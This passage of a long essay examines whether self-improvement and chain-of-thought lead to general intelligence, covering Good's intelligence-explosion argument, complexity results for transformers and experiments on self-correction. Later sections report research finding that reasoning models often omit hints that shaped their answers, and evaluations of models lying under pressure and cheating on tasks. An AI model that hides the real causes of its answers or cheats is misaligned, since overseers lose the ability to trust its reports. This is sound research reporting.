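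A more theoretical objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some conclusions to others. A learner that expects numbers to rise in equal steps needs only 2, 4 and 6 to predict 8. It will do badly if the rule is anything else, but a learner with no expectations could not predict the next number at all. Strong biases make learning fast but narrow, and weakening them enough to make it general also makes it too slow for sizeable problems. Sceptics conclude that no usable learner can be fully general.

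Hall based his reply on the scientific community, and he found this argument the most convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and can spend a career with the wrong bias. But scientists have different biases, and over time the community can find one that suits the problem. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, went against the orthodoxy of its field. Hall saw no upper limit on what science as a whole can learn. He argued that if engineers can build a machine as capable as a person, they can build a community of such machines, which would have universality.

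Hall's argument depends on using one word for both learning about the world and improving oneself. Science shows that people can go on learning about the world, perhaps without limit, but Hall needed to show that a system can go on improving *itself*. Scientists have come to understand planets and atoms without improving their own brains. They do build better instruments and methods, which help with later discoveries, so the step from learning to self-improvement is not absurd, but the history of science does not establish it.

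The reply also works only if the reasoners differ from one another. A thousand copies of one language model share the same weights and probably most of the same biases, so they may all miss something that a thousand different scientists would catch. Scientists also run experiments and criticise one another, which gives them outside feedback that a model checking its own chain-of-thought lacks.

Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He guessed that the average human mind might fall just below that level. He therefore expected a slow takeoff, partly because he thought the first human-level systems would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Contrary to that forecast, language models could write useful code early on, so a weakness in programming is no longer a reason to expect self-improvement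 to be slow.

### People as the test case

Hall's distinctions leave two gaps in the claim that self-improvement and general intelligence go together. First, a human-level mind can reproduce its own abilities without being able to improve them indefinitely. If people built a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, it could presumably build another of the same level, and that one could build a third, but none need be more intelligent than the one before. Second, a narrow program such as the optimiser improves itself, but only within its own small area.

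Greater speed would not close the first gap. Hall estimated that ten years after human-level AI arrived, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on equipment of the same cost. It could then read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but if that kind of mind had a limit, it would only reach that limit sooner.

General intelligence does not seem to require the ability to redesign oneself, because people have general intelligence without it. Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* that a "true AGI" could transform itself as well as the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people were generally intelligent for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons, and are still nowhere near being able to rewire their brains. An AGI might similarly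 not know that it consists of computer code.

Another participant answered that people transform themselves all the time. Language, writing and schools gave later generations mental abilities that earlier ones lacked, and these changes came quickly once they began. A third mentioned caffeine and nicotine and added that people have influenced their own evolution by choosing whom to have children with.

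These replies show that a system can improve itself without editing its brain or weights. A language model's nearest equivalent of writing is its scaffold. A model that adds a good method to a file it reads at the start of every task improves itself roughly as a literate society does. But the replies do not establish that general intelligence requires self-improvement. The participant who praised culture also noted that people had modern bodies for some 200,000 years with comparatively little change. If those early people were generally intelligent, general intelligence can exist for a very long time without much self-improvement.

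Ordinary learning is a harder case. Someone who learns to read changes their brain permanently, but does not plan the change or know what it consists of. If this counts as self-modification, every healthy person has an ability that a chatbot with fixed weights lacks, and it becomes much more plausible that general intelligence requires this ability. But a person who could no longer form lasting memories might still solve an unfamiliar puzzle in an afternoon, so self-modification may be needed more for learning a whole new subject than for reasoning well about a new problem.

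Self-improvement is not *sufficient* for general intelligence either, as the optimiser and EURISKO show. A stronger claim is that a system that improves itself without limit must be general, because it will keep meeting new kinds of obstacle. The optimiser, once its code was as fast as possible, would have to learn about chip design, then physics and manufacturing. Yampolskiy similarly argues that buying more memory does not count as recursive self-improvement, since it makes a system no better at improving itself, but inventing a faster type of memory might. The stronger claim may well be right, but it makes general intelligence a condition for sustained self-improvement. The first few rounds, which a narrow program can also achieve, would not show that a system had general intelligence.

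### When self-rewriting is part of the definition

In the Effective Altruism Forum exchange, the first commenter had asked for an argument that an AGI would be able to transform itself. Another person replied that a "true" AGI would know that it was an AI and that code had created its weights, and would come to understand its training and how to rewrite its own code. This reply was criticized as "question-begging". If "true AGI" means something that can rewrite its own code, the claim is true by definition and doesn't show whether a machine with general intelligence could rewrite its own code.

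The definition would also exclude people, who cannot rewrite the equivalent of their own code. That makes it a poor definition of general intelligence, since people are supposed to exemplify it.

The person who had given the list replied that "true" was not meant as a definition. They said that some future system would inevitably have these abilities, whatever people called it, and that the models of 2023 were already not far off. This reply avoids the circularity by turning the claim into a forecast about self-improving systems. But the claim then no longer links self-improvement to general intelligence, because such a system might not be good at everything else.

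Barten and Yampolskiy had a better argument than their defender did. They defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task at human level. AI research is a cognitive task, so an AGI could do it. But one AGI working at human level would add little to a field that already has many researchers. Their argument for a feedback loop of ever better systems assumes that an AGI would do the research better than people do. Their definition does not justify that assumption, though the ability to run many fast copies of the AGI might.

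### Good's argument and Thorstad's objections

The feedback loop comes from a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

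The argument starts from a machine already far beyond general intelligence, so it cannot show that self-improvement would get a lesser machine there. It also sets no minimum size for the improvements, so each machine could design a better successor while the gains kept shrinking. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent can always design a successor that is another 10% better, the gains never shrink.

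In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad answers that Chalmers has little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and helped to create the computer. This is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Turing also had contemporaries who were more intelligent but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability do not simply rise together.

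Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than that of humans. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a model published in 1960 extended the trend in world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

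Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put in far more money and labour as research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. A defender of Good could reply that AI systems would supply the extra labour, since they can be copied. Thorstad answers that the problems themselves become harder, which would slow any researcher, human or artificial. The dispute then depends on whether the amount of research can grow faster than its difficulty, which is an empirical question.

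Bottlenecks and physical limits are further obstacles. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Factories take time to build, and the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad's last objection is that performance rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in players' ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. Whether growth counts as explosive therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

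Even if all five objections succeed, self-improvement might still take a model from somewhat below general intelligence to somewhat above it. Thorstad accepts that research can speed up for a while before it slows down, and a short period of acceleration might be enough.

### How the gains add up

The geometric sum a / (1 − r), which a LessWrong commenter applied to insights, also describes the disagreement between Chalmers and Thorstad. Here *a* is the size of a system's first improvement to itself, and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. The total is finite only if *r* is below 1.

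The optimiser's gains of 20% and then 3% give an *r* of 0.15. If that ratio held, the program's total efficiency gain would never exceed about 24%, however many times it rewrote itself.

The results can change sharply even before *r* reaches 1. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2*a* to 2.5*a*, which an observer might hardly notice. A slightly smaller rise, from 0.9 to 0.99, increases the total from 10*a* to 100*a*. Someone who saw only the results might think the system had gained a new, all-or-nothing property, when it had become a little better at something it could already do.

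Chalmers's thesis amounts to saying that *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before, stays at 1 or above when gains are measured as percentages. Thorstad expects *r* to fall as ideas run out. If the first gain is *a*, and *r* starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 each round, the gains grow at first, to 1.2*a* and then 1.32*a*. The fourth gain is no larger than the third, later ones shrink, and the total is a little over 8*a*. Early acceleration is therefore poor evidence of unlimited acceleration. An experiment in which every session starts from the original weights, like the one by Fan and colleagues, can measure *a* but not *r*.

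The formula also leaves out time. If the first round takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Some models of an intelligence explosion similarly reach infinity by a fixed date. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model does so after 18 months. In practice, a round may include training a new model or making new chips, and it cannot be shorter than its slowest step.

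The sum treats ability as a single quantity, which suits an optimiser that only has to be fast. Yampolskiy notes that a general system may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement. A coding system could have an *r* above 1 for writing code and gain nothing in medicine or law. To find out whether self-improvement was producing general intelligence, researchers would have to measure gains in areas the system was not trying to improve.

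## What has been proved about chain-of-thought

A language model is a well-defined procedure, so researchers can prove some of what it could do with the best possible weights. They have found that some simple tasks are probably beyond any model that has to answer at once, but become easy when the model writes out the steps.

### Why answering at once limits a model

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a fixed number of layers. The network first turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention collects information for each token from other tokens, and a small calculation then updates each token's numbers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, but the layers run one after another. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of work to produce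 the next token, and a longer question adds work to each round without adding more rounds.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row. Someone repeatedly swaps two cups, and the model is given the list of swaps and has to say where the ball ends up. Following the ball takes one round per swap, so a long list requires more rounds than the model has layers.

A faster method combines swaps in parallel. In the first round, the network combines consecutive swaps in pairs. For example, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves a ball from 1 to 3, from 2 to 1, or from 3 to 2. The next round combines the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers if the list is long enough.

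With three or four cups, a mathematical shortcut keeps the number of rounds the same however many swaps there are. Nobody knows such a shortcut for five cups, and most complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, believe there isn't one. But a network that needed three layers per round could in principle handle a million swaps with 60 layers. The theory is about handling lists of every length, and it doesn't establish the length at which a particular model must fail.

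### Following the ball in writing

A model that can write down the ball's position after each swap needs only the slow method. Here the ball starts under cup 2:

| Cups swapped | Position the model reads back | Position it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

The whole network runs once for each row. It reads the last position it wrote, finds the next swap in the list, and looks up the result in a table of 50 entries, one for each combination of five positions and ten possible swaps. A million swaps require a million written positions, but no step requires more layers.

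Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that suitable weights exist for this task and for any other that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass through its input. The hard part is finding the right swap. To write the third position, the model has to look up the third swap, but attention counts by averaging, so it produces fractions. The count 3 might appear as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/8 at the eighth. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution takes a count *x* at token *i*, forms the list

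(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i),

and rescales it to length 1. When *x* is 3, the result points in the direction (3, 1, −3, −1) whatever *i* is. If the model multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds the products, the total is 1 only if the counts are equal. Attention can therefore pick out the swap whose number matches.

### How power grows with the number of written steps

The same device allows a transformer to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules while moving along an endless tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. A language model cannot change what it has already written, so it records each symbol the machine writes and each move the machine makes. To read the tape, it adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then looks up the last symbol recorded there.

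This construction uses one written token for each step of the machine. Let *n* be the length of the input, *t(n)* the number of written steps, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve in that many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and SPACE is defined the same way for the length of tape. A transformer with t(n) written steps can therefore solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in that time, and only problems that a Turing machine can solve with about that much tape.

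Four complexity classes, or sets of yes-or-no problems grouped by the resources they require, help to show what this means:

- TC⁰ contains problems that a large team could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. Precisely, circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve them, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that each accept any number of inputs.
- NC¹ allows the number of rounds to grow with the logarithm of *n*. Its circuits have logarithmic depth and polynomial size, and each gate has at most two inputs. The five-cup problem is as hard as any in this class.
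- L contains problems that a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*, which is enough to keep track of a few places in the input.
- P contains problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, every problem in NC¹ is in L, and every problem in L is in P. The next table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with others surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

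| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | The five-cup problem, and anything a Turing machine can do in about *n* steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A few written steps add almost nothing to what a transformer can solve. The gain comes when the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. With about *n*² steps, for example, a transformer can work out whether a driver can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets.

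*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result using circuits. A transformer that writes *T* steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can, because it can write down each gate's output in turn and read back the outputs that the next gate needs.

These theorems depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions slightly change how a standard transformer rescales its numbers, and let the numbers have more digits as the text gets longer. They also use an idealised form of attention that ignores every token except the best matches, whereas real models give some weight to all of them. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) removes the idealised attention, but for arbitrary inputs its proof requires the model to have information about how far apart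 tokens are.

The claim that a model *needs* written steps also depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. If it does, a wide enough transformer that answers at once could do everything that one with a polynomial number of written steps can. Most researchers would be astonished by this, but widely held assumptions are sometimes wrong. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this made him a little less confident in a related conjecture.

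### Checking an answer is easier than finding one

That related conjecture, P ≠ NP, matters for a model that judges its own reasoning. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Suppose a school has to fit 50 exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two at once. A model could check a timetable in its chain-of-thought by going through the pairs of exams that share pupils. But there are 10⁵⁰ possible timetables, so it could not check them all.

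If P ≠ NP, which Aaronson considers 96% likely, no method solves every problem of this type within a polynomial number of written steps. A model could then judge finished answers perfectly and still be unable to find a good one. Search helps only if the scores for unfinished attempts show which ones are likely to lead to a solution, or if the model's first ideas are already good.

This limit applies to the hardest cases, and real timetables often have patterns that a good heuristic can use. People face the same limit, so it is not a weakness of language models in particular. But it weakens the idea that general intelligence is mostly the ability to judge strategies, since the quality of the strategies may matter just as much.

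### One model that can run any program

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem allows a different set of weights for every problem, but a chatbot uses the same weights for everything. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer can use chain-of-thought to calculate any function a computer can, given the right prompt for that function. The transformer cannot have memorised all these functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has a finite number of weights, so the prompt acts as the program.

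Their transformer was a mathematical construction, but Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) studied an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They used a Lag system, a simple type of computer that repeatedly reads the beginning of a string of symbols, adds something to the end according to a rule, and deletes from the beginning. Theirs has 2,027 rules and can run any program, and they concluded that Gemini could carry out those rules with the right prompt.

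In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857. An automated process repeatedly revised a prompt for Meta's Llama 4 model, using feedback on which rules the model had got wrong, until the model got them all right. The Lag system only applies these rules, so a model that applies all of them correctly can run any program, as long as the software around it stores the string.

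Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks, whose weights were random. An untrained network cannot follow a prompt, so they trained a separate code that translated the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network and translated its outputs back. Several types of network could apply all 1,857 rules if they were large enough. The researchers concluded that training makes a language model easier to program but does not give it the power to compute.

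The result may be partly due to the code, which was trained. But the experiment also shows that universal computation only requires a network to act as a lookup table with 1,857 entries, with the string serving as memory. If a network of random numbers can do that, then being able to run any program is not a sign of intelligence.

### Finite memory

A real model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it calculates with a fixed number of digits. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, argue that most of the proofs avoid these limits by letting the window or the number of digits grow with the input. Such proofs describe a series of ever larger models, not the single fixed-size model that a company deploys.

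Cui and colleagues worked out what a fixed model can do when its text no longer fits in its context window. Many systems replace older text with a summary. A window of fixed size can hold only finitely many different texts, so a system that keeps nothing else has a finite number of possible states. It could still follow the ball through an endless list of swaps, since it only has to remember one position. But it could not check whether two strings are identical, or whether a sum of two numbers is correct, if the strings and numbers can be arbitrarily long.

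A system that reads from the beginning of a stored text and adds one token to the end at each step is more powerful, and can do whatever a Turing machine can do with a tape whose length is proportional to the input's. The system is Turing-complete if the model can read and write to an external memory, or if the scaffold can run programs in a language such as Python. In the second case, the transformer contributes nothing to the result.

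An ordinary computer also has finite memory, but it counts as Turing-complete if that memory can grow. Whether a language model could use extra memory in this way depends on its scaffold, so the objection about finite memory is a reason to be careful about which system a theorem describes. But a person without pen and paper has limited memory too, so the objection is a poor reason to deny that a model has general intelligence.

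### Why universal computation is not general intelligence

The Lag system of Lewandowski and colleagues simulates a universal Turing machine that has only 15 internal states and two symbols, so its rule table needs at most 30 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. With the right program on its tape, this machine could play chess or predict the weather. If a program for general intelligence exists, the machine could run that too, though extremely slowly. But someone has to supply the program. The machine has no goals, learns nothing about its surroundings and has no way to distinguish a good program from a useless one.

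AIXI, cfoster0's example of a fully general agent, has the opposite problem. As the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000, it considers every program that could be producing what it observes and discards those that don't fit its experience so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of

2^(−ℓ),

where ℓ is its length in bits. A program of 10 bits therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20 bits. AIXI then chooses the action that leads to the highest expected reward, averaged over all these programs and taking its own later choices into account.

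AIXI would learn to act well in a huge range of environments, although its performance depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. It comes close to general intelligence by definition, but no computer can run it. Applying the formula exactly requires determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Programmers can only approximate AIXI, and they must then decide which possibilities to consider first.

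General intelligence in practice requires a program that finds good solutions to unfamiliar problems with a realistic amount of time and memory. None of the theorems shows that a language model has such a program. The 15-state machine doesn't meet this requirement because it can run any program but has no method for choosing one. AIXI doesn't meet it either, because no machine can carry out its excellent method for choosing actions.

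### Whether training finds the right weights

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits on what a transformer can compute also limit what it can learn, but that training may not find weights that solve a problem even when they exist. Later work has narrowed this gap between what a transformer can compute and what it can learn a little. Jiang and colleagues' proof uses a type of transformer that can learn a rule from short examples and apply it to longer ones.

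*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers a learner that sees complete, correct chains of reasoning produced by a rule it can represent. It proves that the difficulty of learning a single step determines how many examples the learner needs, however long the chains are. But the theorem is about imitation, so somebody has to supply the correct chains, and a model trying to invent a method has none to copy. Learning from even a small number of examples can also take an impractical amount of computing.

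These results show that a transformer with chain-of-thought and enough memory is Turing-complete, so it meets the computational precondition for general intelligence. Sceptics can no longer object that a transformer has too few layers to reason at length. But even untrained networks meet this precondition, so if general intelligence has a sharp threshold, that threshold must depend on which program the model runs.

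Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when a language model fails at a task a computer could do, the prompt is in principle at fault, because some other prompt would have worked. That is true, but the prompt for a hard task may have to contain the whole solution, in which case whoever writes it has done the difficult part. They also describe reasoning models as searching for better prompts by writing text that makes a correct answer more likely. A model that could do this for unfamiliar problems would be writing its own program, and it would need to detect when that program was wrong.

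## Experiments on whether models can judge and correct themselves

Noticing an error helps only if the model then replaces the wrong answer with a right one and leaves its right answers alone. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly at first, *b* the chance that reviewing an answer spoils a right one, and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. After the review, the model's accuracy is

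a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reviews its answers and changes 8 of the correct ones to wrong ones. If it also fixes 30% of the 20 originally wrong answers, it gains 6 and ends with 78 correct. If it fixes half of them, it gains 10 and ends with 82.

Reviewing therefore raises accuracy only when

f / b > a / (1 − a).

At 80% accuracy, a model improves its score by reviewing its answers only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% the ratio has to be more than 19, but at 10% it only has to be more than one ninth. A strong model therefore needs excellent judgement just to break even, while a weak one can gain from a review hardly better than a fresh guess.

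### Early successes

In March 2023, a user asked GPT-4 for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it wrote one that did. When the user asked whether the poem met the assignment, GPT-4 apologised and wrote another in which only some of the stanzas rhymed. The older GPT-3.5 also wrote a rhyming poem but answered that the poem didn't rhyme.

GPT-4 could also notice a mistake that it could not correct. It gave 4,114,576,045 as the product of 53,467 and 76,935. When asked whether that was correct, it said no and changed the result to 4,112,858,045, but the right answer is 4,113,483,645. It confirmed its answers when the numbers were small, so it wasn't rejecting everything it had written. These were a handful of trials, but they distinguish detecting an error from correcting it, two abilities that *f* combines.

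Researchers soon turned the idea into general methods. Self-Refine has a model criticise its own draft and rewrite it, several times if necessary. Reflexion has an agent review a failed attempt and start again with the criticism in its prompt. Both reported large improvements in 2023.

### Removing the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated where such improvements came from. In Reflexion and a similar method called RCI, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. The model could never change a right answer to a wrong one, so *b* was zero and accuracy could not fall. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of review both with the key and without it. Review without the key is called intrinsic self-correction.

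The experiments used school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with answer key | Reviewed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
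| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence of reasoning. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers on the common-sense questions, but each question has only five options. After a wrong first choice, trying two of the other four at random would find the right answer half the time.

Some of the loss in accuracy came from the wording of the prompt. The default prompt for GPT-4-Turbo asked it to "report any serious problems you find", which may encourage a model to find some. When the prompt only asked it to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by half a percentage point on each test over two rounds, or one question in a sample of 200. Better wording could therefore prevent most of the loss for a strong model, but none of the prompts tested produced a gain. The accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62%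 in mathematics to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the prompt.

A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look useful. Self-Refine reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task where a model must write a text containing a long list of given words. Huang and colleagues noticed that the request for feedback explained the task more fully than the original instructions had. When they put the full explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and the Self-Refine procedure lowered this to 75.1%.

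Review also uses extra computing, so a fair test compares it with other uses of the same amount of computing. In one experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered each mathematics problem, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. This debate produced nine responses per problem and an accuracy of 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, which requires no judgement of reasoning, raised accuracy to 88.2%.

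Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Later research, reviewed in *AhaPro* (2026), supports this conclusion. It shows that models correct reasoning better when told where the error is, so finding the faulty step was a large part of the difficulty.

### How newer models do

The 2023 result no longer holds as a general rule. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* without outside feedback. They chose tasks on which they thought a second look might help, so their averages are weak evidence about tasks in general, and the differences between the tasks are more informative.

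One task was to find values that satisfy a logical formula, such as "A is true or B is false, and B is true or C is true." As with the exam timetable, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. The tests also included a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles called BBEH and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge. The rates of spoiling and fixing in the table are calculated from the reported counts of changed answers.

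| Model | Task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled (*b*) | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Logical formulas | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
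| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |

When the five models reviewed their answers on the formulas, they removed about two-thirds of their errors on average. This is real self-correction, since nobody told the models which answers were wrong and they hardly ever changed a right one.

The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam is quite different. The model kept only 23% of its correct first answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly because almost nine in ten of its first answers were wrong, but the gain was too small to be statistically significant. A model with perfect judgement would have kept every correct answer. One that forgot its first answer and guessed again would have been right about equally often whether its first answer was right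 or wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was closer to that.

Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily someone could check an answer to each kind of puzzle. Self-correction tended to help more on puzzles rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It helped little or not at all on some tasks, including film recommendation, which has no clear test of success. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse when it self-corrected at Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue on about 99% of turns, whether or not the original was good.

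Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a vote among several fresh answers, so some of the gains may come from extra computation rather than better judgement. This explanation is less likely for the logical formulas, where almost every change was an improvement.

Gemini's gains were small outside the logical formulas. It may have had little left to fix on some tasks, or it may have corrected itself before giving its first answer. Reasoning models do much of their self-correction inside the chain-of-thought, so an experiment that only measures corrections made after the first answer leaves it out.

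*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small language models, including small reasoning models, accuracy falls as self-correction grows beyond a certain length. The length may not be the cause, since a model is likely to write more about questions that are hard for it. Even so, developers cannot assume that letting a model criticise itself for longer will improve its answers.

The argument about general intelligence relies on the premise that a language model can judge its own strategies, and these results support a limited form of that premise. Current models can do this when they can carry out a check themselves, but when the check requires knowledge they lack, they tend to replace one guess with another.

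### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model can judge its own reasoning by rereading its chain-of-thought only if the text records how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such a chain-of-thought faithful.

Researchers can test this by changing or shortening the text and checking whether the answer changes. In the counting example, the model subtracted 66 from 533 and answered 467. A researcher could stop the model after it wrote 66, change the number to 56 and let it continue. An answer of 477 would mean that the model was relying on that line. If the answer stayed at 467, the model might not have been using the line, or it might have detected the false number and ignored it. The first explanation would be evidence against its ability to examine its reasoning and the second evidence for it, so the researcher would have to read what the model wrote next.

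*AhaPro* uses a more elaborate version of this method on rebuses, puzzles in which pictures or the arrangement of letters stand for a phrase. It has the model continue several times from a point where it has run into a conflict, with the earlier reasoning kept or deleted, and with or without a separate search for other solutions. If deleting the earlier reasoning led to more correct answers, that reasoning must have influenced the model by keeping it on a bad idea.

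Another method is to influence a model's answer and check whether the model mentions the influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. So in most of these cases, the chain-of-thought gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint that had helped produce it. These rates may not apply to newer models.

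A model may also do much of its reasoning before it writes anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without a chain-of-thought, OpenAI's model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 7.2 hours, but the uncertainty interval runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so those results give little indication of where it would start to fail. Adding hypothetical benchmarks to the calculation gave an estimate of 28 minutes in one version.

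Even the low figures suggest that the network can do a lot of work without writing it down, though a task that takes a person several minutes may take a model only a moment if it remembers the relevant facts. The more work a model can do this way, the less its chain-of-thought has to contain. The chain-of-thought is most likely to be faithful on problems where the model probably has to use what it writes, such as tracking a ball under five cups through a very long list of swaps.

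Self-evaluation can still be useful when a model's chain-of-thought is unfaithful. The model in the counting example tested its method on the numbers from 1 to 15, and that test was sound regardless of how the model had arrived at the method. Faithfulness matters more when a model tries to explain why it went wrong. If the written reasoning leaves out the real cause, the model may recommend a change to its training that addresses the wrong problem.

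### What models know about themselves

The note to the developers in the counting example was a claim about the model's behaviour over many occasions, not about a single chain-of-thought.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, lying under pressure and cheating on a task. For each one, they measured how often a model behaved this way in different situations, such as questions on different school and university subjects, and then asked the model to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model had identified exactly where it was more likely to misbehave, and 0 would mean that its predictions gave no indication of this.

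When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. In the evaluation of whether models give in to objections, for instance, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. The correlation rose to 0.24 when models could read the exact questions. But it was 0.28 when they read the same questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, so asking models about themselves in particular did not raise the correlation.

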